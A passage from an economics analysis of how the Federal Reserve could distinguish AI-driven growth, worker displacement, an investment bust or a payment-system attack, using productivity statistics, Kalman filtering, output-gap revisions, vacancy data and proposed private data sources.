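| Credit spreads | Stay narrow | Stay narrow | Widen | Widen suddenly | Bust, attack |

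In early December 2026, different measures fit different scenarios. Productivity had just grown quickly, which fits either growth scenario. Young people were struggling to get hired in occupations exposed to AI, as in the displacement scenario, and share prices were falling, as in a bust.

A coming bust looks like shared growth in nearly every row until share prices fall. Lenzu (2026) noted in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* that in the third quarter of 2025, America's largest technology firms for the first time spent more on investment than they earned from operations. Strong spending is poor evidence that AI will succeed, because a successful buildout and a failed one would both begin this way.

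An attack on the payment system would be easier to recognize, since the Fed runs Fedwire and could see missing payments the same day. Productivity figures would hardly help, because an attack that cut a quarter's output by 0.8 percent would lower annualized growth by about 3 points, which is within the normal range for a single quarter.

### Why productivity figures take years to settle the question

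Quarterly productivity growth varies so much that an average over a few quarters is a poor guide to the trend. The usual measure of this uncertainty is:

standard error of the average = standard deviation of quarterly growth / √(number of quarters)

Suppose quarterly growth, at an annual rate, has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the trend rises by 1 point. Statisticians usually want a change to be at least two standard errors before they treat it as real. The standard error of average growth falls to half a point after 36 quarters, so the shift would take about nine years to detect, more than twice Warsh's term as chairman. A 2-point shift would take only 9 quarters, but a half-point shift would take 36 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the Fed knows the old trend exactly. Even then, there is about an even chance that random variation would hide the 1-point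 shift after 36 quarters.

The Fed doesn't need that much certainty to act, and it can update its odds as data arrive. In the fast periods that Williams identified, productivity grew by around 3 percent a year, compared with around 1.5 percent at other times. Musalem's staff put the chance of a high-growth period at 25 percent in early 2026. Assuming the same standard deviation of 3 points, eight quarters averaging 3 percent would raise that chance to only about 48 percent.

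The average since the end of 2019 is 2.3 percent, almost exactly halfway between the fast and slow rates. If a single rate had applied throughout, nearly seven years of this data would raise a 25 percent chance only to about 29 percent.

Longer averages reduce the noise but respond slowly. Daly used a ten-year moving average in November to compare AI with electrification and the internet. If growth rises by one percentage point and stays there, that average rises by only a tenth of a point each year.

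Data revisions add to the problem. The January 2026 jobs report lowered the payroll figures for 2025, according to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026). If statisticians find that people worked 0.5 percent fewer hours and leave output unchanged, productivity turns out 0.5 percent higher, which is half of the one-point shift in the example.

### Williams on recognizing a productivity shift

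Williams devoted his speech in Reykjavík on 28 May 2026 to this difficulty, which he called "the recognition problem". He asked how the economy responds to a shift in productivity growth and what the shift means for monetary policy. He examined earlier shifts rather than speculate about AI's potential.

Productivity growth over a year has ranged from minus 2 to 7 percent, around a long-run average of just over 2 percent. Shifts in the trend that look obvious in hindsight therefore took years to recognize. After productivity slowed in the early 1970s, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend gradually for most of the decade, then cut it sharply in 1979. Professional forecasters also took several years to fully recognize the speed-up of the mid-1990s and the slowdown of the mid-2000s.

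Williams didn't blame this on a failure of imagination. He applied a Kalman filter, a standard method of separating a trend from noise, which in its simplest form is:

new trend estimate = old estimate + K × (latest growth − old estimate)

K, the Kalman gain, determines how much of each surprise counts as a change in the trend. With a hypothetical K of 0.05 a quarter, the estimate would reflect a third of a lasting shift after two years and half after about three and a half. With a larger K, the estimate would reflect the shift sooner, but more noise would count as a change in the trend. The filter's estimates closely matched real forecasters' estimates, including those made long after economists developed the model.

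He then simulated a rise in trend growth in the New York Fed's DSGE model. When everyone recognizes the rise immediately, people feel richer, so they consume more and work less. Real interest rates jump and investment falls sharply. Past productivity booms, by contrast, came with a strong economy and high investment.

The results improve when people in the model learn gradually, at the pace the filter implies. They treat the first gains as a one-time improvement, so consumption and investment both grow faster, hours worked fall much less, and real interest rates rise later. If the gains require new equipment, as they usually do with information technology, the model produces a sustained investment boom and an earlier rise in interest rates.

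In the model, faster productivity growth also lowers inflation for a while. The effect is less than a tenth of a percentage point if people notice the shift at once, but larger and longer-lasting if they are slow to notice it.

Because a lasting shift tends to look temporary at first, and any estimate of it has a wide margin of error, Williams favored robust policies, which work tolerably well even if the policymaker has misread the economy. He did not propose a particular rule or path for interest rates. He acknowledged that other models give different results. In Board staff simulations for the February 2000 FOMC meeting, demand initially grew more than supply, and interest rates had to rise faster.

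AI may not fit Williams's main simulation, in which people are slow to notice a productivity boom that has already started. Investors in AI have spent heavily in anticipation of a boom that may never come, and Williams mentioned research on expected productivity gains only in a footnote. Rising inflation in 2026 is more consistent with expectations running ahead of productivity than with an unnoticed boom, but this is weak evidence because tariffs and fuel prices may also have raised inflation.

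### The mistake of the 1970s

Late recognition of slower growth was especially harmful in the 1970s. In Williams's round numbers, if growth falls from 3 to 1.5 percent a year but policymakers keep assuming 3, after four years they overestimate what the economy can produce by about 6 percent. They see idle capacity that doesn't exist and keep interest rates too low, so inflation rises. According to Money and Banking, the economist Athanasios Orphanides argued in 1999 that misjudging the economy's capacity was the primary underlying cause of the high inflation of the 1970s.

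The Fed could repeat this error if AI disappoints after an investment boom that has already raised measured productivity. If AI instead raises trend growth without the Fed noticing, the Fed will underestimate the economy's capacity.

Estimates of capacity are still unreliable. Money and Banking compared the first official estimate of the output gap with the current one for each of 111 quarters since 1993. The average revision was 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 quarters the first estimate had the wrong sign, showing slack when output was above capacity or the reverse.

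The errors also lasted for years. Every first estimate from 2002 to 2014 made the economy look weaker relative to its capacity than economists now think it was. The average error was 1.5 percentage points, enough to change the Taylor rule's interest rate by 0.75 percentage points.

Orphanides suggested responding to changes in the output gap instead of its level, because he found the errors in the changes were about a tenth as large. If policymakers overestimate capacity by 6 percent this year and next, they still get the change in the gap right. But the method works less well while the trend is shifting, because the error in estimated capacity grows every year, by 1.5 points in the example.

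### What the Fed's staff track

The July 2026 staff note by Soto and colleagues is a guide to public data that might give earlier signs. They arranged the data in the order in which a major technology's effects usually appear in an economy.

| Stage | Main data | Main limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and costs | Length of tasks AI can complete, cost of AI chips, Korean chip export prices | The tasks are mostly software work, and the costs leave out reorganizing a firm |
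| Investment and adoption | Technology companies' capital spending, data center construction, computer investment, US chip production, Census adoption survey | Some spending has nothing to do with AI, and the survey doesn't measure how heavily firms use it |
| Productivity and labor | Productivity by exposure to AI, unemployment and participation by age, layoffs and job openings | Exposed industries may differ for other reasons |

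The task measure comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. It records how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The note includes Korean prices because Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. It doesn't include a series for token prices because many contracts are private and a better model may need fewer tokens for the same job.

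Investment figures can overstate or understate spending on AI. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, and much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries. But large technology companies increasingly lease data centers, and their reported capital spending may leave out part of that capacity.

Because much of the equipment is imported, Soto and colleagues subtracted estimated imports when they calculated AI's contribution to GDP. They found that AI-related spending still contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through early 2026, though the amount varied widely between quarters.

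A fall in investment would be hard to interpret. Companies might have built enough data centers, which is compatible with shared growth. They might instead have come to expect lower returns or found it harder to borrow, which would look more like the start of a bust.

Soto and colleagues named three possible signs of a broader change: a sustained shift in the job market for exposed groups, capital spending that starts to coincide with productivity gains, and productivity rising faster in exposed industries than in others. In July they judged that the economy was in a "buildout phase", without broad displacement. Their data file is better suited to detecting displacement than a bust because it has no series for share prices or credit spreads, which the Fed tracks separately in its financial stability work.

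### Telling displacement from weak demand

The unemployment rate rises in both the displacement scenario and a bust. Job vacancies can help distinguish them. A common simplified formula is:

job-finding rate = m × √(vacancies / unemployed people)

Here m measures how easily workers and vacancies match. Suppose there is one vacancy for each unemployed person and 25 percent of the unemployed find work each month. If that rate drops to 20 percent because vacancies have fallen to 0.64 per unemployed person, demand is weak. If it drops to 20 percent while there is still one vacancy per unemployed person, m must have fallen from 25 to 20 percent, which suggests that displaced workers don't fit the available jobs.

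Money and Banking recommended a more detailed version of this approach, based on work by Regis Barnichon and Andrew Figura. It is less useful for studying people who never enter the labor force, which is one reason Soto and colleagues track participation among people aged 20 to 24.

The share of work hours assisted by AI and AI's share of electricity use could also show how far AI has spread. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expected both to differ sharply by 2030 depending on whether AI progress was slow or rapid. A St. Louis Fed study estimated that AI assisted 1.3 to 5.4 percent of work hours in late 2024, and experts expect roughly 18 percent by 2030. A high figure would make it less likely that the technology had failed, but it wouldn't show whether workers were sharing the gains.

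### What private data could add

Warsh wants more up-to-date information. One of his task forces is meant to improve the "quality and timeliness of real economic signals", as quoted in Hutcheson's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* (2026). The task force's leaders include Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist known for using private and real-time data, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026).

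Payroll companies could show hiring by age and occupation within weeks, and card companies could show whether wealthy households were cutting back after a market fall. AI companies could report which industries buy their tokens. Faster data would shorten the delay but wouldn't by itself solve the problem of noise, because observing ten years of productivity growth would still take ten years.

The Fed could learn more from detailed data on firms. Suppose productivity growth at individual firms has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the Fed can compare 10,000 firms that use AI with 10,000 that don't. The standard error of the difference is about 0.28 points, so the Fed could detect a one-point gap within a year. But firms that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway.

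According to Money and Banking, nobody can yet link firms' AI use to their prices, staff and output. It proposed that the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis do this together. Private data can fill some gaps, but a payroll company's customers may not be typical, and an AI company has an interest in how its figures look and can stop supplying them.

Money and Banking also proposed that the Fed announce in advance which evidence would change its view of the scenarios and then report on it regularly. This would make it harder for officials to pick numbers that supported what they already believed.

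### When scenarios overlap or follow each other

Most of these tests assume that one scenario happens at a time. Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent for a year, stalls for a year after a market crash, then grows by 3 percent for two more years. The four-year average is 2.25 percent, halfway between Williams's fast and slow rates. An economist could not tell from that average alone which trend the economy was on.

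A recession can also look like displacement. In 2009, US output per hour rose quickly because firms cut hours faster than output fell. If the same thing happened after an AI crash, productivity and unemployment would rise together, even if AI had replaced nobody. Total output would help distinguish the two, since it falls in a recession but grows faster than usual in Warsh's displacement scenario.

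The Fed can use the vacancy formula to detect some mixtures of weak demand and poor matching. If m falls from 25 to 20 percent and vacancies also fall to 0.64 per unemployed person, the job-finding rate drops to 16 percent. The Fed could not identify both causes from the unemployment rate alone.

After a stock market crash, the best evidence about later productivity would probably be whether firms kept using AI. If share prices fell while AI-assisted work hours kept rising, productivity gains might still follow, as they did after the dot-com crash.
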